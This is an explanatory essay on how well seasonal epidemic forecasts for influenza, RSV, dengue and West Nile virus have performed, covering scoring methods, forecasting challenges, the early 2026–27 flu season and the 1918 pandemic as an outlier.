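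The RSV result shows why forecasters should settle the details of a question in advance. The CDC had expected a peak within 20% of the previous season's. In its evaluation, it called the fall from 3.9 to 3.0 approximately 20% and counted the forecast as consistent with the outcome. Those rounded figures give a fall of 23%, and the unrounded ones would give at least about 21%. In its March update, though, the CDC had put the rate for the peak week at 3.2, a fall of 18%, so the forecast was right on the March figures and narrowly wrong once the rate was revised to 3.0.

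Peak dates were easier to forecast for some diseases than for others.

| Disease | Median date | 50% interval | Actual peak week ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 12 January | 31 December to 9 February | 3 January |
| Influenza | 10 January | 27 December to 8 February | 27 December |
| COVID-19 | 2 January | 26 December to 12 January | 3 January |
| RSV | 5 January | 27 December to 18 January | 21 February |

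RSV usually peaks in December or January, and its peak week began four weeks after the forecast interval ended. The Metaculus forecasters also gave a 30% chance that influenza would peak in February or March. Influenza peaked in December. However, IZ Summit Partners' *Immunize Weekly Summary* (2026) describes a second wave, of influenza B, that peaked in March, so a late peak was a reasonable possibility.

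Two of the four 50% intervals for peak size contained the outcome, as did two or three of the four for peak date, depending on whether an influenza peak at the very edge of its interval counts. That is about half, as expected, but eight intervals are a weak test. If each interval had only a 30% chance of containing the outcome and the intervals were independent, four or more of the eight would still do so about 19% of the time. These intervals were also far from independent, because the combined peak depends on the other three.

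The WIS can compare the Metaculus forecasts with forecasts that repeat last season's peaks. For influenza, the Metaculus interval was 2.8 wide and the outcome was 2.1 above it, so the interval score is 2.8 + 4 × 2.1, or 11.2. The median was 3.5 too low, so the WIS is (½ × 3.5 + ¼ × 11.2)/1.5, or 3.03.

| Disease | WIS of Metaculus | WIS of last season's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 3.03 | 0.20 |
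| COVID-19 | 1.75 | 2.20 |
| RSV | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Average | 1.71 | 1.10 |

Metaculus did better for COVID-19 and RSV, but its result for influenza outweighed both. After a record influenza peak, the forecasters had expected a much smaller one, as had anyone who relied on the fact that the CDC had never seen two high-severity seasons in a row. On a log scale, which measures errors in proportion to the size of the peak, Metaculus did slightly better, averaging 0.32 compared with 0.34. It also did better for the combined peak, at 1.30 compared with 2.90. The choice of scale should depend on what the forecast is for. The plain scale suits a hospital, which has to find a bed for every patient whatever the disease.

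A forecast can be far off if it assumes that a better year will follow a bad one. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters predicted 721 US measles cases in 2026, with a 50% interval of 306 to 1,572, partly because years with many cases had usually been followed by years with far fewer. They allowed for falling vaccination rates, but not enough. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update March 2026* (2026) gives a median of 5,326 cases for the same year.

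### Officials and a model in Pennsylvania

Public health officials know things that a short record of past seasons does not include. Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, tested whether this knowledge improves forecasts. At a workshop on 20 November 2024, they asked 114 officials and disease modellers about the coming influenza season in Pennsylvania, allowing five minutes for each question. They compared the answers with those of a simple computer model that spread probability around the few values recorded since 2021–22.

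One question was how many people would go into hospital with influenza at the peak. The three previous peaks were 200, 1,299 and 933, and the participants chose from eight ranges, the highest being 1,401 or more. The actual peak was 4,318. Only 5% of the 103 answers were in the top range, and the model gave it a 7% chance. Both forecasts did worse than giving the eight ranges equal probabilities of 12.5%. The rule for records in an exchangeable series would also have been a useful warning, because it gives the fourth season a one in four chance of beating the first three.

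The officials recognised that the 2021–22 influenza season was unusual. Only 3% of them chose a peak of 200 or fewer, while the model gave that range a 21% chance because influenza had been that low in 2021–22. But many of the officials also relied on recent history, though one wrote, "my data scientist eye loves patterns, but: what if I'm wrong?"

Hoyt and colleagues also report that the officials were better at predicting whether H3 viruses would dominate, but the evidence for this is poor. They asked the officials for the probability that H3 would dominate the season, and 25% answered 40%. Hoyt and colleagues treated this as a 25% chance that H3 would cause between 40% and 50% of cases, the range that included the actual figure of 40%. But the probability that H3 will dominate is different from its share of cases. An official who was certain that H3 would cause 45% of cases should have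 given a very low probability that it would dominate. H3 did not reach a majority, so it would have been fairer to score each official's answer with the Brier score.

### Dengue in Peru and Puerto Rico

One state and one winter can't show which methods work in general. In 2015 US government agencies ran a larger test with dengue, a mosquito-borne viral disease that is seasonal but causes major epidemics only every few years. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues, 2019) compared 16 teams' forecasts for Iquitos in Peru and San Juan in Puerto Rico. Each team predicted the peak week, the number of cases in that week and the season's total.

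The teams received data up to 2008–09 and submitted forecasts for the last four seasons in that data. They then had two weeks to forecast the four seasons from 2009–10 to 2012–13 with the same methods. For each season they made 13 forecasts, four weeks apart, using only data from before each forecast date. The organisers scored the probabilities with the logarithmic score. Forecasting the later seasons was a stricter test than scoring a method on the data used to build it, but those seasons were already over, and the teams had complete case counts, which would arrive late in a real epidemic.

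The organisers used two comparison forecasts. One gave every outcome the same probability, such as 1/52 for each possible peak week. The other was SARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts from recent values and those from the same time of year in earlier seasons. Early in the season, many teams scored worse than the equal-probability forecast. By week 12 of 2012–13, some forecasts suggested that the peak might be among the lowest on record and others that it might be among the highest. Several teams had given zero probability to an outcome that happened, and the organisers changed those zeros to 0.001 to keep the scores finite.

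SARIMA, a simple statistical method, had the best overall calibration and the best forecasts of the peak week, although some teams beat it on the other two targets. Teams that used climate data scored slightly lower than those that didn't, and teams that modelled how dengue spreads scored lower than those that used purely statistical methods. Climate affects dengue because mosquitoes need warm weather and water, but past dengue seasons already reflect the usual climate. Extra variables also give a model more ways to fit chance patterns in the record. The teams differed in many other ways, so these comparisons don't show that adding climate data to a given model would make it worse.

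An ensemble, which averaged the probabilities from the 16 teams and SARIMA, was the only forecast to beat equal probabilities on every target. Part of the reason is that the logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithmic score of an average forecast can never be worse than the average of the separate scores. Suppose one model gives the actual outcome 40% and another gives it 2%. Their scores are −0.92 and −3.91, which average −2.41. The average of their probabilities, 21%, scores −1.56. This ensemble also beat most of its members, which averaging doesn't guarantee.

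Forecasts scored worse in seasons with higher peaks, when they mattered most. For each standard deviation increase in a season's peak, the average score fell by 0.43, which means the forecasts gave about 35% less probability to what actually happened. Scores were also lower in seasons with late peaks. Johansson and colleagues conclude that the seasonal cycle is generally predictable but that large epidemics are the hardest to predict. The forecasting methods had few large epidemics to learn from in either city, and a method that is cautious about predicting extremes will usually score well in the many ordinary seasons.

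Freitas, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) forecast a whole season of dengue in Brazil from past case numbers alone, in *A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases*. Brazil had 1.44 million cases in 2022–23, just above the model's 75th percentile of 1.41 million. The next season it had 6.45 million, compared with the model's median of 1.07 million and 90th percentile of 2.22 million.

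If a model is well calibrated, the actual number of cases should fall below its 90th percentile nine times in ten, so one season above it doesn't prove that the model failed. The regional figures are more worrying because 70 of Brazil's 118 health districts exceeded their 90th percentile in 2023–24, when about 12 should do so on average. Even in 2022–23, which looked fairly ordinary nationally, 30 districts did. Districts share weather and viruses, so they may well have bad years together, but dengue was also spreading into the south, where past figures were too low to be a good guide. After the record season was added to the data, the model's 90th percentile for 2024–25 rose by 71%, to 3.80 million cases.

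*Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control* describes a 2024 forecasting challenge in Brazil in which six teams made forecasts for five states. No model was best everywhere, and combining models helped in the record season, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks*. By 2025 the challenge had grown to 15 teams and 19 models (Coelho, 2025, *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025*).

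### West Nile virus, county by county

In 2020 a CDC challenge tested forecasts of West Nile virus in many more places, 3,108 US counties. Mosquitoes pass the virus from birds to people, mostly in late summer, and fewer than 1% of infected people develop severe disease of the brain or nerves. The CDC invited teams to forecast the number of these severe cases in each county that year. *Evaluation of an open forecasting challenge to assess skill* (Holcomb, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from 15 teams. The first forecasts were due at the end of April, and teams could update them until the end of July.

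Each forecast divided the probability among 15 ranges, from zero cases to more than 200. Only 181 counties reported any cases, so a forecast of zero for every county was right for 94% of them. It still had a poor average logarithmic score, −0.58, even after the organisers limited the penalty for each miss to −10. Giving all 15 ranges equal probability was worse, at −2.71. A forecast that averaged the teams' forecasts and a historical model scored −0.36 in April and −0.25 in July.

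The historical model fitted a separate negative binomial distribution to each county's past cases and used no weather, mosquito or population data. Only one team's final forecast scored higher, by 0.007, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unlike in the dengue challenge, the ensemble did not beat the historical model. County case histories already reflect local differences in climate, birds and mosquitoes, so adding data on those differences may provide little new information.

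The results also show why calibration and skill need separate checks. Holcomb and colleagues grouped the stated probabilities into ranges such as 20% to 30%, and calculated:

calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ(p̄ₖ − ōₖ)²

For each group *k*, nₖ is the number of predictions, p̄ₖ is their average probability and ōₖ is the share that came true. The formula gives one part of the Brier score. A forecast that gave all 15 ranges equal probability did extremely well on this part, because exactly one range must come true in each county, so a probability of 1/15 is right on average. But it gave Los Angeles the same chance of cases as a county that had never had any. To measure how well forecasts separated counties, Holcomb and colleagues calculated the chance that a random county with cases had received a higher probability of cases than a random county without. The equal-probability forecast scored 50%,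 no better than guessing, and the best forecast scored 87.5%.

Harp, Holcomb and colleagues (2025) compared eight teams' forecasts from a second challenge in *Evaluation of the 2022 West Nile virus forecasting challenge, USA*, using the WIS after taking logarithms of the case numbers. The ensemble narrowly beat the historical county model, scoring 0.058 against 0.059. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to a skill of only about 2%. A model that used one distribution for all counties scored 0.088, so using each county's own history improved the score by 33%. In the 49 counties that together had about half of all past cases, where good forecasts would be most useful, the ensemble was not clearly better than the historical model.

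Teams that used climate or population data scored better than those that didn't in the 2020 challenge, but worse in the 2022 challenge. There were so few teams, all using the data in different ways, that one badly designed model could reverse the result.

Most forecasts for 2022 were too low. The ensemble's county medians add up to 425 cases, but 826 people fell seriously ill. Adding medians explains part of this gap. If 1,000 counties each have a 10% chance of one case, each county's median is zero, but the expected total is 100. An official who needs a national total should therefore ask for a forecast of that total rather than add up the local ones. Adding medians does not affect the WIS, however, and on average about 53% of the teams' scores came from outcomes above what they had forecast.

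A county's historical distribution also gives almost the same forecast every year, so it can show where bad outbreaks are more likely but not when one will happen. In 2021 Maricopa County, Arizona, reported 956 severe cases, nearly five times its previous record and more than 20 times its median. Forecasting a year like that requires information that changes from season to season.

Some evidence suggests that climate data can improve on the historical model if forecasters combine counties into larger regions. In *A Regionally Determined Climate‐Informed West Nile Virus Forecast Technique*, Harp, Holcomb and colleagues (2026) divided most of the affected area into 11 regions with similar ecology. For each region, they chose the one or two monthly climate measures most closely related to cases, most often measures of drought or temperature. In tests on the years 2005 to 2022, the weighted interval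 score was about 19% better than the historical model's with one measure and about 22% better with two. The 95% intervals for these gains are wide, roughly 5% to 28% and 7% to 31%.

The real gain may be smaller. For each test year, the researchers refitted the model without that year's data, but they appear to have chosen the climate measures using all 18 years. They had six measures and ten months to choose from, or 60 combinations per region, and with so few years some would look useful by chance. The forecasts could also use weather up to July, while teams in the CDC's challenges had to submit their first forecasts by the end of April, before anyone knew how hot or dry the early summer would be.

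## Revising the forecast once the season has begun

Forecasts often improve after the season starts, as the combined West Nile forecast did between April and July 2020. Influenza forecasters can revise more often because US hospitals report admissions every week. It is hard to decide how much weight to give a few weeks of new figures relative to data from past seasons.

### Reshaping past seasons to fit the current one

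With 15 or 20 seasons on record, few will match the current one so far in both timing and size, so a forecaster who looks only at what happened next in those seasons has few examples to forecast from. In *Pancasting*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Brooks (2020) describes a way to get more out of a short record by altering the past curves, which show the percentage of doctor's visits that are for influenza-like illness. For the 2013–14 season, Brooks and colleagues had 15 earlier seasons to use and left out the pandemic season of 2009–10.

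The computer smooths each past season into a curve, picks one at random, and changes its peak week, its height and its width:

new curve(i) = b + (θ − b)/(M − b) × [f(m + (i − μ)/ν) − b]

Here f is the past curve, which peaks at height M in week m, and b is the level above which the CDC considers influenza active. The new curve peaks at height θ in week μ. The stretch, ν, lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and a higher value gives a broader season. For the whole United States, the new curves peak roughly between week 51 and week 10, at roughly 2% to 8% of visits, as past curves did.

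Each new curve then gets a weight that depends on how well it fits the figures since week 40. If the random noise has a standard deviation of σ, the weight is proportional to:

exp[−Σ (yᵢ − f(i))² / (2σ²)]

In this formula, yᵢ is the reported figure for week *i* and f(i) is the value on the new curve. If σ is 0.2 percentage points, and curve A misses by 0.1 points every week and curve B by 0.3, then A has 2.7 times the weight of B after one week and 55 times after four. To find the chance of a January peak, the forecaster divides the combined weight of the curves that peak in January by the total weight of all the curves. The forecaster repeats the calculation each week with the new figure.

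These weights can favor one curve too strongly because the formula treats each week's miss as independent. In the autumn of 2006, the number of clinics reporting in one group of eastern states rose from about 30 to over 100, and the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness jumped. A change like that can make a good curve miss for weeks in a row. Four misses with the same cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, so a ratio of 55 would be much too high.

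The range of peak heights also affects the forecast. The method makes every height in the range equally likely, so half the new curves peak above 5% even if few past seasons did. It gives almost no chance to a peak well above 8%, and no amount of early data can change that.

Brooks also describes methods that build the rest of the season one week at a time. One of them randomly draws a change in the figure from the same point in a past season, giving more weight to seasons with similar recent figures. It adds that change to the latest figure and repeats this for each week until the season ends. Running the whole simulation many times gives a range of possible seasons.

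A season simulated this way can follow one past winter in November and another in January. The ranges are therefore wider than those from methods that keep each past season whole, and in Brooks's tests they included more of the actual outcomes. A weighted combination of several methods did at least as well overall as the best single method.

### Correcting the latest figures

Any method that relies on the latest figures has to allow for late reports. Brooks found that forecasts look better when tested with the final figures than with the incomplete ones available at the time.

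In *Anatomy of a seasonal influenza epidemic forecast*, Moss, Zarebski and colleagues used a simple correction for incomplete case counts in five Australian cities. If last week's count had grown by 50 cases since it first appeared, they assumed that this week's count could also grow by up to 50. When they made their forecast for Sydney on 4 August 2016, laboratories had reported 838 cases for the week ending 31 July. The correction gave an upper estimate of 1,238, and the final count was 1,191.

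The upper estimates differed from the final counts by an average of 5% to 13% in four of the cities, but by more than 30% in Melbourne, where reports took longer to arrive. The method is also likely to underestimate counts while an epidemic is growing, because each week then has more cases reported late than the week before.

### Completing a partly observed season

In *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) adapted the technology behind AI image generators. Their model, Influpaint, represents an influenza season as a picture, with weeks along one side, places along the other, and brightness showing the number of hospital admissions. During training, the researchers add random noise to pictures of seasons, and the model learns to remove it step by step. It can then start from pure noise and generate a season resembling those it learned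 from.

To make a forecast, the researchers fix the weeks already observed and have the model fill in the rest. They do this 512 times, and the spread of the completed seasons gives the probabilities. Early in a season, some completed seasons may show admissions rising over the next three weeks while others show them falling, a split that a single central forecast would not show.

Image generators learn from vast numbers of pictures, but Influpaint had only 20 seasons of real data. Lemaitre and Lessler added 1,240 simulated seasons from other influenza models and repeated the real seasons so that the real ones made up 30% of the training data. Training on only real seasons made the weighted interval score (WIS) 9% worse, and training on only simulated ones made it 12% worse.

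Influpaint took part in FluSight, a challenge in which the CDC collects weekly forecasts of influenza admissions for the next few weeks. The table shows the results of its real-time forecasts.

| Season | Rank by average error | Rank by WIS relative to the comparison forecast | Outcomes inside the 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 9th of 17 | 10th of 17 | 36% |
| 2023–24 | 24th of 27 | 20th of 27 | 29% |
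| 2024–25 | 1st of 36 | 11th of 36 | 15% |

In 2024–25 Influpaint also ranked first on the plain WIS, but 11th when the score was relative to the comparison forecast. If every team had forecast the same weeks and states, that adjustment would normally leave the ranking unchanged. Influpaint's first place is therefore probably partly due to differences in which weeks and states the teams forecast.

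The intervals became less reliable each season. In 2024–25 even the 90% intervals contained the outcome only 53% of the time. The central forecasts were still accurate enough to earn a good score, but a hospital manager who relied on the 90% intervals would have seen outcomes fall outside them almost half the time.

The latest version of Influpaint did better when Lemaitre and Lessler ran it on past data. Its 50% intervals contained the outcome 48% of the time in 2023–24 and 51% in 2024–25, and its WIS was 6% and 19% better than the FluSight ensemble's. These tests were easier than the real challenge because they used final admission counts. The researchers also used the same two seasons to compare designs, including different mixes of real and simulated data. A season not used in designing the model would be a fairer test.

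### The Australian season of 2017

Moss and colleagues simulated many epidemics for each of several Australian cities, and each week gave more weight to the simulations that matched the reported cases. In 2016 they started with a very wide range of possible epidemics. Their forecasts of the peak week were vague and inaccurate until cases clearly began to rise, 5 to 8 weeks before the peak. In the last five weeks before the peak, the forecasts were within one week of it in the three Queensland cities and within two weeks in Sydney. The 2017 season fell outside the forecasters' starting assumptions.

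For 2017 the forecasters favoured simulations with peaks similar in date and size to those of past seasons. The early forecasts of the peak week were much narrower than in 2016, and they were accurate because influenza peaked at about the usual time. But the number of cases grew beyond anything the starting assumptions allowed, and by July and August the forecasts of the peak week were also wrong.

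The error in size also caused an error in timing. In the simulations, a fixed share of infections became reported cases, so matching a very high number of cases required a huge number of infections. Those infections would leave too few people who could still catch influenza, and the simulated epidemic would peak too soon.

Moss and colleagues then quadrupled the share of infections that they assumed would become reported cases. They based this on expert opinion and their experience in 2015, and acknowledged having no strong evidence against a threefold or fivefold increase. The forecasts of the peak week improved greatly, but the change came only two weeks before the peak in Sydney and the Gold Coast, three weeks before it in Brisbane and Toowoomba, and five weeks before it in Melbourne. The forecasts underestimated the size of the peak in all five cities.

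The fourfold change also leaves the size of the 2017 season in doubt. The Australian data did not include the number of tests, so some of the apparent increase may have come from doctors testing more people during a season known to be bad.

A forecaster can start from past seasons and still give some chance to a season bigger than any on record. Each week's figures can then raise that chance, which they could not do if it started at zero. Suppose the forecaster starts at 5%, and each week's figures are three times as likely in a record-breaking season as in an ordinary one. After three weeks, the chance has risen to 59%.

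### The early start of 2026–27

The 2026–27 influenza season in the United States is a current test of these methods. According to Epic Research's *Influenza Season Is Here Early This Year* (2026), which uses patient records, influenza visits reached 140.6 per 100,000 patients in the week of 13 September. The rate in the same week was 76.8 in 2024 and 65.6 in 2025, and neither season reached 140 until early November, about seven weeks later. The share of influenza tests that came back positive was also the highest for mid-September in five years, so more testing alone does not explain the rise.

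This could be an ordinary season that has moved forward, or it could be a larger season. Early figures often can't separate the two. If visits grow at a constant rate *r*, then:

A × exp[r(t + d)] = [A × exp(rd)] × exp(rt)

The left side describes a season running *d* weeks early, and the right side describes one on the normal schedule but larger by a factor of exp(rd). The two curves are identical until growth slows. September's figures fitted both a season seven weeks earlier than 2025's and one 2.1 times as large. Last season peaked at more than 40,000 admissions in the week ending 27 December. Moving it seven weeks earlier would give the same peak around 8 November, while scaling it up would give a peak of more than 85,000 at the end of December.

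Past early starts somewhat support the milder reading. The table combines the September visit rates with hospital admission rates per 100,000 people. The week 49 figures come from *Flu admissions hit 3rd-highest early season level in 15 years* in Becker's Hospital Review.

| Season | Visits in mid-September | Admissions by week 49 | Admissions in the whole season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 94.6 | 36.1 | 62.1 |
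| 2023–24 | 101.5 | 9.5 | 79.6 |
| 2024–25 | 76.8 | 6.9 or less | 127.1 |
| 2025–26 | 65.6 | 6.9 | between 79.6 and 102.9 |

The two seasons with the most visits in September ended with the fewest admissions. September 2025 had the fewest visits, but that season's peak visit rate was up to 90% higher than in the previous two seasons, according to Epic Research. With only four seasons, though, the two with the most September visits would also have the fewest admissions one time in six by chance.

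The table also shows why a forecaster can't simply scale up the early admissions. By week 49, the 2022–23 season had 58% of its eventual admissions, but 2023–24 had only 12%. If the rate this season reaches 25 by week 49, the first percentage would give a season total of 43 and the second about 210.

Early starts can also come before large epidemics. Mackay (2026), in *Did flu season start early in America?*, points out that Australia has had early starts followed by big or broad peaks, most recently in 2025. The CDC says that an early start does not necessarily lead to a higher peak or a more severe season. That is consistent with all these cases, but a hospital can't use it to decide how many beds to prepare.

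By late November, hospital admissions had ruled out both simple forecasts based on last season. Endemicity's *Influenza*, a web page that tracks CDC hospital data, gives 17,955 admissions for the week ending 28 November, 75% more than three weeks earlier. That implies about 10,300 admissions in the week ending 7 November. If last season's pattern had simply arrived seven weeks earlier, admissions that week would have been near the peak of 40,000.

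Scaling up last season does not match the actual count either. *3 states with high virus levels*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports about 4,960 admissions for the week ending 29 November 2025. Multiplying that by 2.1 gives roughly 10,600, far below the actual 17,955.

Admissions have grown more slowly this season. They rose by about 20% a week in November 2026, compared with nearly 70% a week in the four weeks before last season's peak, when they grew eightfold. At that faster pace, last season's admissions would have passed 17,955 around the middle of December 2025. This season's lead had therefore shrunk from seven weeks in September to two or three weeks by the end of November, although the September figure is based on visits and the November figure on admissions.

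The lead over 2022–23 may have disappeared too. In September the share of positive tests was nearly twice as high as in 2022, but *Map shows where flu cases are surging ahead of Thanksgiving* (Gibbs, 2026) reports 11.8% for a week in mid-November, compared with 14.7% around Thanksgiving in 2022. The comparison is rough because the 2022 figure is from slightly later in the season.

Slow growth from an early start suggests a longer, flatter season, which Brooks's method can represent by stretching a past curve. Slow growth doesn't rule out a high peak, because cold weather and holiday gatherings could still speed up transmission. Last season's admissions were also low until mid-November.

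The evidence about the virus is mixed. According to the CDC, 98.8% of the influenza A viruses that public health laboratories subtyped in the week ending 21 November were H1N1. Becker's Hospital Review reports that researchers have linked the early start to a single mutation that may help the virus evade existing immunity. If more people are susceptible, the season could be larger as well as earlier. However, Mackay notes that some researchers consider the mutation's effect modest, and that the effect seems weaker in people born before the 2009 pandemic. Older people, who account for most influenza deaths, may therefore have better protection than children.

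Choosing a reference class is difficult here because no recent season had both an early start and a dominant H1N1 virus. H1N1 last dominated in the United States in 2018–19, when the admission rate was an ordinary 63.6. The best match for the early start, 2022–23, was mostly H3N2. Forecasters who combine the early start with H1N1 dominance therefore have to make an assumption about how the two interact.

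In late November, the CDC forecast between 10,900 and 41,400 admissions for the week ending 12 December, a very wide range. There were 17,955 admissions in the week ending 28 November. They would have to fall by 22% a week to reach the lower figure, which would mean the peak had already passed. To reach the upper figure, which would match last season's peak, they would have to grow by 52% a week. If admissions kept growing at November's rate, they would reach about 26,000.

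The outcome for that week is not yet known. In the week ending 28 November, 30 states had high or very high levels of influenza-like illness, nearly double the number a week earlier, according to the CDC's report of 4 December. ABC News' *Flu is surging across the US, fueled by shopping and holiday gatherings* (2026) also gives the CDC's estimates of at least 85,000 hospitalisations and 4,800 deaths for the season so far.

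Some of the jump in states may be a holiday effect, because the week included Thanksgiving. Brooks found that the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness tends to be higher in holiday weeks than expected from the surrounding weeks. One likely reason is that people put off routine appointments, so acute illness accounts for a larger share of visits. The number of hospital admissions does not have this problem, and it was also rising.

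The CDC still rated the season as low severity in early December. A forecaster can infer little about January from that rating, because it reflects only the worst week so far.

### How weekly forecasts have scored

*A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting in the United States* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) compared weekly influenza forecasts from 22 models over seven seasons, from 2010–11 to 2016–17. More than half consistently beat a forecast based on past seasons' averages when predicting influenza-like illness one to three weeks ahead, and they also did better at predicting the timing and size of the peak.

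The most recent results come from the CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). Teams submitted forecasts from 53 models between November 2025 and May 2026, and 39 of the models had enough forecasts to be ranked. The ensemble that the CDC uses in its public messages ranked seventh and was one of 12 models that consistently beat the comparison forecast nationally, in every state and in Washington DC.

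Seventh place is a good result for a forecast that can be chosen without hindsight. A hospital manager in November could not have known which six models would do better. For example, Influpaint rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top in a single year, though its designers had changed it in between.

The ensemble did worst when admissions were changing fastest. Its 50% and 95% intervals missed both the steep rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. Hospitals most needed a warning just before the December rise. In the last week of that month, 8.2% of doctor's visits were for influenza-like illness, the highest share for that week in six years (RT Magazine, 2026).

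The way FluSight combines forecasts may contribute to this weakness. As Lemaitre and Lessler explain, the ensemble takes the median of the models' values at each quantile. If three models give 95% intervals of 10,000 to 20,000, 12,000 to 22,000, and 30,000 to 40,000 admissions, the ensemble's interval is 12,000 to 22,000, which excludes the third model's entire interval. Averaging the models' probabilities, as the dengue ensemble did, would leave almost a third of the probability above 30,000.

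FluSight's comparison forecast repeats the previous week's admissions, so beating it doesn't show that a model is better than a seasonal average. A model based only on the usual rise in admissions in December and fall in February could beat it in many weeks. The results from 2025–26 therefore can't confirm those of Reich and colleagues, who compared models with a historical average and used a different measure of influenza.

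The best simple forecast to compare against depends on the season. For the week ending 28 November 2026, the figure from two weeks earlier, which Gibbs gives as 11,734, would have been about 6,200 too low as a forecast. The figure from the same week of 2025 would have been about 13,000 too low. In an unusually early season, recent figures can predict better than figures from the same week in earlier years, so an evaluation should include both comparisons.

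Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have not done better than these models so far. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, studied 16 markets on Polymarket between January and May 2026, each on the total US influenza admission rate up to a particular week. The markets scored at about the 17th percentile of the FluSight models, and the ensemble beat them on every measure.

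Dudley and Magdaleno also tested whether adding the markets could improve the ensemble. The best mixture gave the markets no weight on either the Brier or the logarithmic score. The researchers chose the weight after seeing the results, which should make any useful information in the markets easier to find, so this is fairly strong evidence within the sample that the markets added nothing.

Some of the bets were irrational. A season's total admission rate can't normally fall, but in the first market 7.8% of the probability was on values below the latest reported total. That share dropped to about 1% by weeks 4 and 5. Experienced traders usually correct such mistakes by profiting from them, but trading in these markets averaged only $15,000 to $25,000 a week.

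Sixteen markets on one platform in one season are a small sample, and consecutive weekly totals are closely related. The markets also opened only in January, after admissions had peaked, so the study could not test whether bettors would have predicted the December rise. Dudley and Magdaleno averaged each market's score over its whole lifetime, which they argue favours the markets because later prices can reflect newer information. But the average also includes the earliest prices, some of which bettors may have set before the FluSight teams submitted their forecasts, so the scoring may have been slightly unfair to the bettors.

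## Why forecasts from earlier winters would have missed 1918

A careful forecaster in late 1917 would have been wrong about the size, timing and victims of the 1918 influenza epidemic. The US death rate from influenza and pneumonia in 1918 was 3.6 times the average of the previous 18 years. By comparison, the severe US influenza season of 2024–25 brought about twice as many hospital admissions as a typical recent season. The 1918 epidemic peaked in October, when influenza was normally rare, and killed huge numbers of people in their twenties and thirties.

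### A forecast made in late 1917

Since 1900, federal statisticians had published yearly death rates for the states whose records they considered complete enough. CDC's *Leading Causes of Death, 1900-1998* gives a slightly revised version of these rates. From 1900 to 1917, deaths from influenza and pneumonia per 100,000 people were:

202.2, 197.2, 161.3, 169.3, 192.1, 169.3, 156.3, 180.0, 150.9, 148.1, 155.9, 145.4, 138.4, 140.8, 132.4, 145.9, 163.3, 164.5

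The mean is 161.9 and the standard deviation is 20.3. The formula used earlier for hospital admissions gives this 95% prediction interval for the next year:

161.9 ± 2.11 × 20.3 × √(1 + 1/18), or 118 to 206

All 18 past rates lie inside that interval, so the forecaster would have had no reason to think it too narrow. The rate for 1918 was 588.5. The table compares this forecast with one on a log scale and one that extends a straight trend line.

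| Method | Central forecast | 95% interval | Distance of 1918 from the forecast (standard deviations) | Chance of a rate that high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scale | 162 | 118 to 206 | 21 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Log scale | 161 | 123 to 210 | 10.6 | 1 in 200 million |
| Trend line | 137 | 101 to 172 | 30 | 1 in 200 trillion |

The log scale halves the distance between 1918 and the forecast, but 10.6 standard deviations is still extremely far. The trend line does worst because death rates had been falling by about 2.6 a year, which lowers its forecast, and because past rates lie closer to the line than to the average, which makes the standard deviation smaller. Allowing for a trend usually improves a forecast for an ordinary year, but for 1918 it would have made the forecaster more confident in a less accurate forecast.

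The forecaster would not have had the figure for 1917, because the official report for that year, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1916 — Influenza –18,886*, came out in 1919. Leaving 1917 out hardly matters, because 1918 is then 20.4 standard deviations above the mean instead of 21. The figures published at the time were also slightly different. *Mortality Statistics 1918*, published in 1920, gives 167 for 1917 and 583.2 for 1918.

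Poor records cannot explain the jump either. States had to register only 90% of deaths to qualify, and Lohr (2025), in *Vital Statistics During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, thinks some probably missed more than 10%. But if registrars had missed 10% of deaths in every earlier year and none in 1918, the true average for the earlier years would still have been only about 180 per 100,000. More states joined over the years, raising the population covered from about 20 million to 79 million, but no plausible difference between states could more than triple the rate. Doctors did not simply relabel other deaths as influenza, because the death rate from all causes rose by 413 per 100,000 between 1917 and 1918, almost as much as the rise of 424 in the rate from influenza and pneumonia.

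The death rate from all causes in 1918 was 1,810 per 100,000, which is 10 standard deviations above the trend line. A forecaster who ignored the trend might have thought the year much less strange, because the rate was just 5% above the rate in 1900 and 2.6 standard deviations above the average for 1900 to 1917. The comparison with that average is misleading because death rates had fallen steeply since 1900, which inflates the standard deviation.

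### What a near-zero probability means

Taken literally, a chance of 1 in 200 million means one such year in 200 million years. A wrong model is a much more likely explanation for what happened to Americans in 1918 than bad luck that rare.

Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose a forecaster in 1917 was 99.9% sure of the log-scale model, but gave a 0.1% chance to a vague rival idea, that terrible epidemics happen and that a rate as high as 588.5 has a 1% chance each year. After 1918, the odds in favour of the rival are:

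(0.001 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 1/200,000,000) ≈ 2,000 to 1

The rival doesn't have to be a good theory. It only has to give the event a probability that isn't practically zero.

The model's average and its estimate of how much ordinary years differ were both reasonable. The error was the assumption that a bell curve fitted to 18 ordinary years also described years unlike any of them. The 1/(n + 1) rule, which doesn't require a bell curve, would have given a 1 in 19 chance of a new record.

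### An October peak

The calendar-year rates don't show the timing of the epidemic, which continued into 1919. The U.S. Public Health Service later calculated excess deaths from influenza and pneumonia for each epidemic, using monthly records from Massachusetts and then records from groups of large cities. The epidemic of 1918–19 caused 550.5 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 35 cities. Deaths were above normal for 31 weeks, from mid-September to mid-April, and peaked in the week of 16 October.

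The same list has 15 epidemics from 1890 to 1917, all of which peaked between December and May. A forecaster would have expected the next one to peak in those months too. But after 15 such epidemics, Laplace's rule of succession still gives about a 6% chance of a peak at another time of year. The October peak in 1918 was therefore surprising, but far less so than the number of deaths.
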